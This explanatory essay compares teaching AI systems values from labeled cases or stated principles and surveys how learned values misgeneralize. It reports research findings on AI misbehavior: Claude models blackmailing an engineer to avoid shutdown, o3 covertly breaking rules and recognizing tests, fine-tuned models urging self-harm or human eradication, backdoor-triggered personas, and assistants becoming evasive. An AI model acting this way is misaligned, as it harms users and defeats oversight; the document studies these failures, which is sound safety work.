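| Dispute | Principle | Exception at issue | Main reason for the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Treat others as you would wish to be treated | Africans | Skin color and supposed inferiority |
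| Sex between men | Punish only to prevent greater harm | Acts that most people find disgusting | Disgust |
| Animals | Suffering matters | Suffering of animals | Animals can't reason or talk |
| Women's rights | Adults should be equal before the law | Women | A supposed female nature |
| Lying | Tell the truth | Murderers looking for a victim | The victim's life |
| Sterilization | The public welfare may override a person's control of her body | Severe and permanent harm | The person's claim to have children |

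In the first four disputes, the exception denied somebody a protection that others enjoyed, and its defenders could not give a good reason for it. In the last two, the exception would have protected somebody from serious harm, and the reason for it was obvious. So a principle seems more trustworthy when it extends a protection to people (or animals) who lack it than when it takes one away. This fits the earlier advice to distrust clauses that nobody can explain.

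Mill's record supports the first half of this rule. In *On Liberty* (1859) he said that his principle of freedom did not apply to peoples he called barbarians, and that a despot could rule them for their own improvement. His claim that they needed improvement closely resembled the claims about female nature that he later rejected.

The rule is less precise than it looks. Kant wrote that the duty to be truthful "makes no distinction between persons", which sounds much like the Germantown protest. He could say that he was extending a protection, the right not to be lied to, even to murderers. The difference is in who stands to lose by the principle. The Quakers wanted slaveholders to give up something they had no right to, whereas Kant's householder risks his friend's life for the sake of his own truthfulness. Augustine told a story about a bishop, Firmus, who refused either to lie about a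 fugitive or to betray him, and who endured torture himself as a result.

People can also describe almost any policy as an extension of concern. Governments in Canada, Australia and the United States took indigenous children from their parents, and officials said they were giving the children the benefits of education. It is safer to ask the people affected or, if that isn't possible, to find out how they would see it, as the Germantown Quakers did when they asked slaveholders to imagine being sold. Holmes did neither when he wrote that sacrifices like sterilization were "often not felt to be such by those concerned". Virginia also sterilized Carrie Buck's younger sister Doris, telling her that the operation was for her appendix. She and her husband badly wanted children, and she learned only decades later why they had never had any.

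## Teaching an AI values from labeled cases or from stated principles

The people in these historical disputes had to choose between a principle and the common judgment about a case. Developers who want an AI system to act on human values face a similar choice. They can train it on people's verdicts about particular cases or on written principles. Most of this work concerns large language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers then train them further to behave as intended.

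### Learning from cases

The route from cases usually has three steps:

1. People label cases. They may judge whether a described act is wrong, or choose the better of two answers to the same question.
2. Developers train a model to predict the labels, so that it can also label cases nobody has judged.
3. They use those predictions as a score and train the AI system by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more frequent.

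Step 2 is literally curve fitting, with the labels as the data.

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether language models can predict moral judgments. It has separate parts for justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the utilitarian part, a model has to rank two situations by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. This tests only a small part of utilitarianism, which also compares the well-being of different people. Hendrycks and colleagues chose cases with clear answers, which reduces noise but makes a high score weak evidence about how a model would handle Footbridge.

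In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined existing datasets, including part of ETHICS, into a much larger collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, and trained a language model called Delphi to predict them. Given the description "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi outputs "it's bad". On examples held out from training, Delphi matched the labels 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no such training, matched them 60.2% of the time, or 82.8% when its prompt included some labeled examples.

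In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also measured how accuracy grew with data. Training on fewer than 2,000 examples, a thousandth of the full set, gave 86.9% accuracy, and training on all of them gave 93.2%. A thousand times as much data therefore only roughly halved the error rate. Variety also mattered, as a mixture of bare descriptions ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") gave better results than a set of bare descriptions seven times as large.

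Delphi's verdicts often changed sensibly with the details. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. Written rules covering all such details would need an enormous number of clauses.

Delphi was less reliable when only the wording changed. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports Delphi's responses to questionnaires designed for people. Delphi disagreed both with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and with the statement that such an action may be wrong, although one of the two must be true. It labeled 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a salad. An article in Nautilus noted that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable.

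Delphi gave the usual verdicts on Switch ("It's ok") and Footbridge ("It's not ok"), but these verdicts alone can't show whether it had learned the clause against killing a person as a means or a rule about violent words. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* offers the simpler explanation that "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch". Delphi also condemned sacrificing one person for others in eight further dilemmas.

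### Whose judgments the labels record

Most of the people who supplied Delphi's labels were educated, white and American, and testing Delphi on held-out examples from the same people can't reveal a prejudice they shared. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested it against an outside standard, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted a mistake whenever Delphi disagreed with one.

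Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreements may therefore have been about the facts, since many poor people cannot exercise these rights in practice. Because the researchers already knew which bias to look for, they could add about 200,000 labeled answers chosen largely to cover questions about race, gender and other identities. This reduced disagreement with the original wording to 0.7%.

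People also disagree about the right label for some cases. An early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" about abortion, and a later one answered "It's acceptable". *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* cites a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most. A system with one label per case has to treat one of these groups as mistaken. Taking the majority's answer is a good way to remove random labeling errors, but the split over abortion comes from a real difference of opinion.

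Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of people's judgments, not a guide to right and wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that produces moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This objection seems strongest at step 3, when developers turn a prediction of what people think into a target for behavior. For example, a self-driving car should not act on the weight that the Moral Machine models gave to fitness and social status.

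### Learning from principles

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. It works roughly as follows:

1. Developers write a list of principles, which they call a constitution.
2. A model answers requests that invite harmful replies. It then criticizes each answer by one of the principles and rewrites it, and developers train it on the rewritten answers.
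3. The retrained model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and another model picks the answer that better fits a principle drawn from the list.
4. Developers train a *preference model* to predict these choices, and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the aim as giving a model explicit values that people can inspect, rather than leaving them implicit in human ratings. But steps 3 and 4 still teach from labeled cases, with a model supplying the labels. A model that applies a fixed list may well label more consistently than a crowd of human raters. If it misinterprets a principle, though, the same mistake will affect every label that depends on that principle, and collecting more labels won't correct it.

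Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked how short a constitution could be. They wanted to discourage traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They trained one preference model on labels based on specific principles, four for each of five traits, and another on the same questions and answers with labels based on general principles that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". Any difference between the two models therefore came from the principles.

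The general principles did nearly as well on some traits and slightly worse on average. They did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity. On these, the preference model chose the harmless answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to what is good for humanity. A preference model that learned the general principles from a wider range of questions was also better at detecting ordinary harmful language than one trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

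Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants with these scores. An assistant that learned from the general principles and from human ratings of helpfulness was almost as harmless as one trained with the usual constitution, and it expressed much less interest in power. Without the helpfulness ratings, the assistant became evasive as training continued. Declining to answer is an easy way to avoid harming humanity, and a short principle that doesn't mention usefulness permits it.

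The general principles worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion weights. Models with up to 52 billion weights, trained on the same labels, did much worse. "Do what's best for humanity" is short only for a reader who already knows a great deal about people. Like the word "welfare" in a utilitarian theory, it leaves most of its complexity unstated, and the model has to fill in the details from its earlier training. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem", because the model's interpretation will depend on the language, culture and period of the text it learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may struggle to detect the resulting slant before they release the system.

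A longer constitution leaves less to interpretation, but someone has to choose what goes in it. *C3AI* (2025) started with 58 of Anthropic's principles and used 300 conversations to select the 15 most informative, robust and important. This method uses cases to choose principles, much as a philosopher uses judgments about cases to decide which clauses a theory needs.

OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, published in December 2024, teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Developers first give a model the rules and collect examples in which it works out how they apply to a request. They then remove the rules from the prompts and train on the examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules. During reinforcement learning, another model, which is given the rules, scores the answers. OpenAI reported that the trained models resisted attempts to trick them into harmful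 answers better than earlier models did, and refused fewer harmless requests. Cruder methods usually improve one of these and worsen the other.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long essay that mostly explains its reasons and asks for good judgment, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. One of its arguments is that training on a narrow rule can generalize badly. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, the model might learn to care more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. Unlike the casebook's 200 isolated exceptions, a clause learned this way could affect cases far from the ones it was written for, as experiments on narrow training have also suggested.

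### Right actions with and without reasons

If a principle's main contribution is the reason it gives, examples that include reasons should teach more than examples that show only the right action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In staged situations that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

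They then generated many similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not taken the unethical option. This reduced the rate only to 15%. For another dataset, they generated the answers with added instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instructions before training. The model behaved properly in these transcripts too, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons.

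In the most efficient dataset, users rather than the AI faced the dilemmas. They described situations in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave them careful advice. The table compares the results. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Amount | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Staged situations, right action | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
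| Staged situations, right action with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice dataset also improved the model's results on a broader automated check for misbehavior. Training on right actions in staged situations had improved results on the staged tests but not on that kind of check, as we would expect if the model had learned to recognize the tests. Most of the benefit came from having a model rewrite each piece of advice after rereading it beside the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

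A plausible explanation is that fewer rules fit an example when it includes a reason. Ten thousand refusals to commit blackmail are compatible with many rules, including "never blackmail anyone" and "be careful when an email mentions an affair". An answer that explains that blackmail uses private information to coerce people is compatible with fewer of them. The reason also has implications for threats and leaks that appear nowhere in the data, so it can constrain a model's behavior in those cases too.

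But this experiment can't show that the reasons caused all of the improvement. The added instructions changed the model's answers in other ways, and the researchers tried several instructions and reported the best. A cleaner test would delete only the reasons from the same answers. Differences in the amount of data are a less likely explanation, because some of the comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues also worked on their own company's models, mostly small and medium-sized. They warn that a rate of zero on their tests would not guarantee safety elsewhere.

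The same researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Together these cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. To some extent, they seem to have learned a description of a good character without adopting it.

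### Consistency and correctness

Developers can also train a model's principles and behavior to agree with each other, which is close to what philosophers do in reflective equilibrium. *Self-CTRL* (2026) does this with 756 examples from eight categories of request, such as requests for hate speech. Agreement between the model's stated rules and its answers also improved in two categories and on some principles that were left out of training. But as the paper points out, a model that says it refuses every request and does so is consistent. As in reflective equilibrium, such agreement is not evidence that the rules are right.

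*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its method trains a model on the scores it gives its own moral arguments. Training removed some noise. The share of highly ambiguous dilemmas on which the model changed its verdict when the options appeared in reverse order fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But training left a shared bias almost unchanged. The model sided with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before training, and it accepted the user's framing of the problem slightly more often.

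Giving the original model demonstrations in its prompt, without training it, further reduced the order effect, to 2.1%, and how often it sided with the storyteller, to 26.8%. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. It also described 32 of 587 easy cases as impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without the demonstrations.

The reasons a model gives may not explain its verdicts. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tested whether models' verdicts on moral dilemmas stay the same when the wording changes from positive to negative. Verdicts could flip with the wording, and the stated reasoning didn't always match the verdict. Training on good explanations might therefore teach a model to write good explanations without making its verdicts depend on them. The staged tests that Kutasov and colleagues used are better evidence than questionnaires because they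 record what the model does.

### Cases unlike the training data

Training on labeled cases seems to work best for new combinations of familiar details, as with the bear and the child, but the model may have learned the wrong feature. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi had trouble with questions that a collection of everyday judgments would not cover, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

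Principles can cover such cases more easily, and developers can change them without collecting new labels. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training request with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool. The model has to learn to apply principles in general, which lets users give it a new constitution later. There is no independent way to check whether an answer applies a principle correctly, so the method uses language models to compare the revised answers with earlier drafts.

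A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, produced some of the strongest results on unfamiliar cases. The researchers used deliberative alignment to teach models principles against secretly breaking rules. In 26 kinds of test unlike the training situations, covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of the drop occurred because the model recognized that it was being tested, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

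These results support the view that principles and reasons help models apply a verdict in new situations. They are much weaker evidence about new moral questions. Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so researchers can count the failures, but Parfit's paradox has no agreed answer against which to score a model. A model trained on good reasoning might apply it to questions about billions of future people, but the experiments don't show whether its conclusions would be better than ours.

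### Combining the two

Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid of Delphi and written rules. Given a description of an act, the program collects Delphi's verdicts on the act, its parts and paraphrases of the description. It adds verdicts based on ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions and bases its answer on that set. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the program has a fixed procedure for deciding which judgments to reject. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on provocative questions from the public, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

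In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed the *moral graph*, which collects values for particular kinds of situation. A chatbot asks people how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion, and what they would attend to in making a good choice. It summarizes each answer as a value. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that situation, and each judgment becomes an arrow in the graph. A model can follow the value that ranks highest in these comparisons.

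They tried this with 500 Americans, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if it didn't favor their own value. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had appointed these women as experts. This is an advantage if shared bias often comes from people judging situations they have never faced. Still, agreement that a process is fair doesn't make its results correct, and all the participants came from one country.

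K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed *case repositories* in 2023 as a supplement to constitutions. Researchers begin with real questions people might ask an AI system in some field, such as law. Experts identify the features that matter, a language model varies them to produce new cases, and members of the public judge those cases. The repository works like legal precedent and can show how a vague principle applies.

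Even with precedents, someone has to decide which earlier case a new one resembles. A lawyer might group two requests for advice about eviction because both tenants are behind on the rent, or separate them because only one has a court date tomorrow. The proposal asks experts to name such features in advance, which makes that decision easier to inspect and harder to adjust afterward.

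## Recognizing when an AI's values have generalized wrongly

Whether developers teach an AI system with labeled cases or written principles, it will meet situations its training didn't cover, and somebody has to judge whether it has extended its values correctly. Here, an AI system's values are stable patterns in what it brings about or avoids, whatever goes on inside it. We need a standard to call such a pattern a mistake, which could be what the designers intended, what people would endorse on reflection, or what the system itself would have endorsed under its earlier values.

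### Three standards that can disagree

Suppose a supermarket trains a shopping assistant on labeled conversations. The designers want it to recommend cheap, healthy meals from the supermarket's shelves. In every training conversation, the cheapest healthy meal happens to be one the supermarket sells, so the system learns to help customers eat well for little money. Further training then broadens this into a concern for the welfare of everyone, including animals.

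A customer now asks for a cheap dinner. The designers want the assistant to suggest the supermarket's chicken. Under its earlier values, it would have suggested the same chicken from a cheaper shop across the street. Instead, it suggests lentils. If people would conclude on reflection that a chicken's suffering matters more than the pleasure of eating it, they would endorse the lentils, even though the designers and the earlier version of the assistant would not.

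Designers' intentions are the easiest standard to find out, but designers can share the prejudices of their time. Most people probably care in the end about what they would conclude after reflection, but nobody can run that reflection as a test, and different people may reach different conclusions. A developer can keep a copy of the old system and have it judge the new one, but this helps only if the old values were good, since a system trained on a slaveholder's judgments would reject any improvement.

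Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by measuring behavior that is bad by every standard, such as advising users to electrocute themselves. We can learn a good deal from their results about how values go wrong, but not much about whether a disputed case like the lentils was a mistake.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The clearest early demonstrations used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The table lists this result with three others from the same study.

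| Task | What held throughout training | What the agent did when this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin | The coin was at the right-hand end | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Find cheese in a maze | The cheese was in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
| Find a yellow line in a maze | The target was both yellow and a line | Chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time |
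| Open chests with keys | There were twice as many chests as keys | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is pursuing some reward and one in which it is following a fixed policy with no goal. The agent has misgeneralized if its path looks more like the pursuit of a reward but earns little of the reward that the designers intended.

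Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further training would get it to perform well. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and collected repeated penalties. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal.

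Researchers found something similar in a language model without using reinforcement learning. They showed the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask the user about. Then they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, and it replied, "What's 6?"

In each case at least two rules fitted the training data, and the agent learned one that the designers didn't want. Testing CoinRun agents on new levels would not have revealed this if the coin had stayed at the right-hand end. Similarly, testing on held-out trolley cases can't distinguish "don't push people" from "don't kill people as a means".

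More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. The maze agents were harder to correct, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region in training. Shah and colleagues trained one agent in games of 25 steps, so short that monsters were almost always present. In longer games, this agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, while an agent trained on 100 steps did not. But designers can add the right variety only if they know which regularity the agent might be relying on.

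A success rate can also mislead by suggesting partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed at random. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Insecure code and old bird names

A more worrying example came from language models in February 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already had safety training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small new dataset. In their 6,000 examples, an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user.

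Afterward, about 20% of the model's answers to open questions unrelated to programming were harmful or hostile. They included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make money quickly, and calls to eradicate humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% for some models.

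Models fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the change. The models seem to have generalized from the bad intention that the original examples implied.

In December 2025 Betley and other colleagues reported stranger cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They trained another on 90 harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. A third model learned the goals of the good robot in the second Terminator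 film. When told the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot.

These inferences are understandable. Someone who reads a list of nineteenth-century bird names might well guess that the writer lived in the nineteenth century, because that would explain all the names at once. The model's mistake was to apply that guess to everything else it did. A person checking the 90 facts one at a time would have found nothing to remove.

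### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

A model trained on a dataset of bad financial advice could learn the broad rule "give bad advice" or the narrow rule "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else". Both rules fit every example, but the examples never reward the model for giving good advice on other topics. A learner with a simplicity bias would therefore tend to adopt the broad rule.

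Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this idea in 2026. They confined a model's misbehavior to the subject of its training by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favored misbehavior across subjects, which fitted the data more efficiently and withstood random disturbances better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for an easier way to confine the misbehavior by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data just as well while behaving clearly better on other subjects.

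Another possible explanation is forgetting, since any further training may overwrite some of the earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum, with the highest-rated answers in one dataset and the lowest-rated in another. Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, although the lowest-rated answers caused more. Forgetting probably contributes, but it can't explain why fine-tuning on secure code did no harm in Betley's experiment.

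Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment is less general than it looks. They measured how far the original model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, were from the training data's average for each of 822 prompts from real users. After fine-tuning, the model's answers tended to be more evil for prompts closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. But they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network, so this figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt.

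When Li and colleagues switched training data between advice and code formats without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested a claim by Soligo's group that different misaligned models share one internal direction of misalignment, which researchers could remove. In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it behave worse.

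So "give bad advice" is too broad a description of what these models learned. The rule appears to have less effect on inputs further from the training data, which that description doesn't predict. A penalty for complexity may still explain why the misbehavior spreads at all.

### Replications and repairs in 2026

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with publicly downloadable weights on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on 3,202 items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the control models hardly changed.

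The score for each change is the increase in misbehavior divided by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterward, its score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). A rise from 50% to 75%, for example, scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, which barely changed on any dataset. Qwen's low score may reflect the fine-tuning technique more than the model's values, because the technique left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence.

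The original eight-question test missed a lot. The eight models, when fine-tuned on insecure code, had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but their average discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

Some reports of quick recovery turned out to be unreliable when checked more closely. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, just 40 examples of good advice seemed to stop the misbehavior, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched their lengths, they could misalign the model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment but concluded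 that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data.

Several repairs work on standard tests. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior or explains it, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Developers can also mix good examples into the bad data or train on good examples afterward. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods often remove the misbehavior from ordinary conversations, but that it can return when a prompt contains cues that resemble the training examples.

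Even an instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training can bring the behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between the model's activations is a better predictor of which prompts will do this than similarity between the texts. This could help developers with access to the model's internals decide which prompts to test.

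*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment fell in at least 96% of 75 matched runs, whichever threshold the researchers used to call an answer misaligned. The average fall was small, between 1.6 and 6.7 percentage points. Reflective equilibrium would lead us to expect that consistency training can entrench misalignment, as the title warns, since making a system agree with itself can fix a bad value in place as easily as a good one.

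### Whether values tend to become simpler

Emergent misalignment happens to a model during training, but an AI system might also simplify its values by a process more like moral philosophy. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) defines this process as an agent learning to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In his clearest human example, utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and conflicts with others.

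Ngo thinks agents trade simplicity against *conservatism*, the preservation of their existing values, much as scientists trade simplicity against fit to the data. He worries that an advanced AI might start with values its users approve of only in some situations, such as curiosity and gaining access to more tools, and systematize them into the goal of gaining power over the world. But he thinks the result could also be good, for example if the AI combined human morality with cooperation toward other AIs into benevolence toward all agents.

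A common objection is that an agent need not systematize its values so strongly. When two values conflict, most people follow whichever feels stronger at the time, and they manage well enough. Learning can also make rules more complicated. A beginner at chess learns what each piece is worth, and an expert learns positions in which those values are wrong. An agent might also use a broad value only as a convenient summary. For example, a minister who loves two particular people might promote economic growth for their sake without caring any less about them.

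Ngo argues that unsystematized values are often undefined. Someone with a rule against lying and a rule against causing pain has no way to decide what to do when the rules conflict, or what counts as a lie. A capable mind would probably notice such gaps and try to fill them. This seems right, but a mind could fill them by adding a clause for each conflict as it comes up, which would make its values longer to state. So the gaps give a mind a reason to revise its values, but not to replace them with a single value.

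Ngo doubts the extreme version, in which an AI ends up maximizing something absurdly simple, such as the number of molecules of a certain shape. The AI's earlier values would count strongly against that goal, and large networks have less need than human brains to save space. Simplicity also depends on the concepts an agent already uses, so "human flourishing" may be almost as simple for the AI as a molecular shape. Ngo also describes an opposite process, *value concretization*, in which an AI that cares about acquiring resources in general comes to care only about money, after training in which money was the only resource.

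He considers both full systematizing and full conserving undesirable. An agent that conserves all its values keeps its confusions and prejudices, while one that systematizes them all will give up values that mattered. Nobody has a theory that identifies the right amount of systematizing, and reflective equilibrium doesn't specify it either.

### Too much shaping and too little

Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), describes a similar dilemma for AI developers. He imagines a future AI that learns somewhat as he thinks the brain does. A fixed reward function scores what happens, and a learning process keeps adjusting the AI's desires to predict that score. If this sculpting continues long enough, the desires will match the reward function so closely that they reproduce its mistakes. An AI rewarded when people give positive feedback might learn to force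 them to give it.

Stopping the process early leaves the AI with whatever desires it had at the time. These may rest on vague concepts like "helpfulness", which were clear enough in familiar situations but may not be in new ones. For example, Byrnes asks whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith.

Byrnes argues that this differs from ordinary underfitting and overfitting. In the textbook case, the true pattern is simple and the noise is complicated, so a model learns the truth first and the errors later. Stopping training early, or penalizing complexity, then keeps the truth and leaves out the errors. But the desire that developers want an AI to have may be no simpler than one they don't want. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the AI to keep track of what other people believe. Byrnes expects an AI to learn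 the bad version first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them, in which case stopping early wouldn't help.

Byrnes seems right. People giving feedback miss every successful deception, so the errors in this reward are a shared bias, like those found in moral judgments. A preference for simple rules protects against noise but not against an error that has a simple pattern. He therefore looks at ways to block some changes in desire and allow others. He thinks human compassion may work like this, because it is shaped by experience with people who are present and isn't unlearned when they are absent.

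Byrnes also thinks that when people meet a strange case, they can think about it from different angles and consult their moral instincts again. "Human flourishing" seems easy to extend to new cases because anyone who asks whether something counts as flourishing is partly asking whether it seems good. An AI with only a learned concept of flourishing could not make this check.

One reader of the post replied that language models already reason about fairly unfamiliar cases with moral intuitions from their training, and that much of human morality comes from culture anyway. The reader added that for most of history people's instincts had let them tolerate slavery in plain view. Both points have some force, but they suggest only that consulting instincts again protects people less well than Byrnes implies, and not that AI systems have a better safeguard.

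### Signs and tests

An AI's values can underfit what people wanted when one broad trait replaces many values. They can also overfit it, when the system gives the right answers only to familiar wording. The CoinRun agent fits neither description well, because its rule was simple and matched every training case.

| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Underfit: one trait has replaced several values | Unrelated behaviors get worse together, or the verdict stays the same whatever the details | Cases in which two of the intended values conflict, with a separate score for each behavior |
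| Overfit: right answers on familiar wording only | Verdicts change when only the wording, order or format does | The same case reworded or in a new format, including the format of the training data |
| A wrong rule that fits all the training cases | Near-perfect scores until some regularity of the training data breaks | Cases that break one regularity at a time |

Cases where the intended value conflicts with a simpler one are important because an assistant that has learned the simpler value can still do well on ordinary cases. Suppose developers want an assistant to praise good business plans and criticize bad ones, but it has learned only to agree with the user. If users judge their own plans correctly 95% of the time, the assistant will be right about 95% of ordinary plans but wrong about every plan that its user misjudges.

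This test needs an agreed answer to each conflict. Developers can easily agree on answers about business plans, but they may disagree about whether an assistant should tell a grieving son that his father died in pain. The scores are also uncertain because language models usually do the grading. On 200 answers that Li and colleagues graded by hand, their scores correlated with the model's at only about 0.6. The choice of questions matters too. Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of emergent misalignment on a standard test of harmful requests, because the misbehavior mostly appears in answers to harmless questions.

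Reworded cases have the opposite difficulty, because the tester has to know which changes in wording are morally irrelevant. Delphi was right to change its verdict between killing a bear to save a child and killing one to please a child, though the descriptions differ by only one word. Testers can also try only a few of the possible rewordings, and the results on conditional misalignment show that a model can pass all the usual rewordings and fail on an unusual cue. Breaking one regularity at a time has the same limit, since testers must first think of the regularity.

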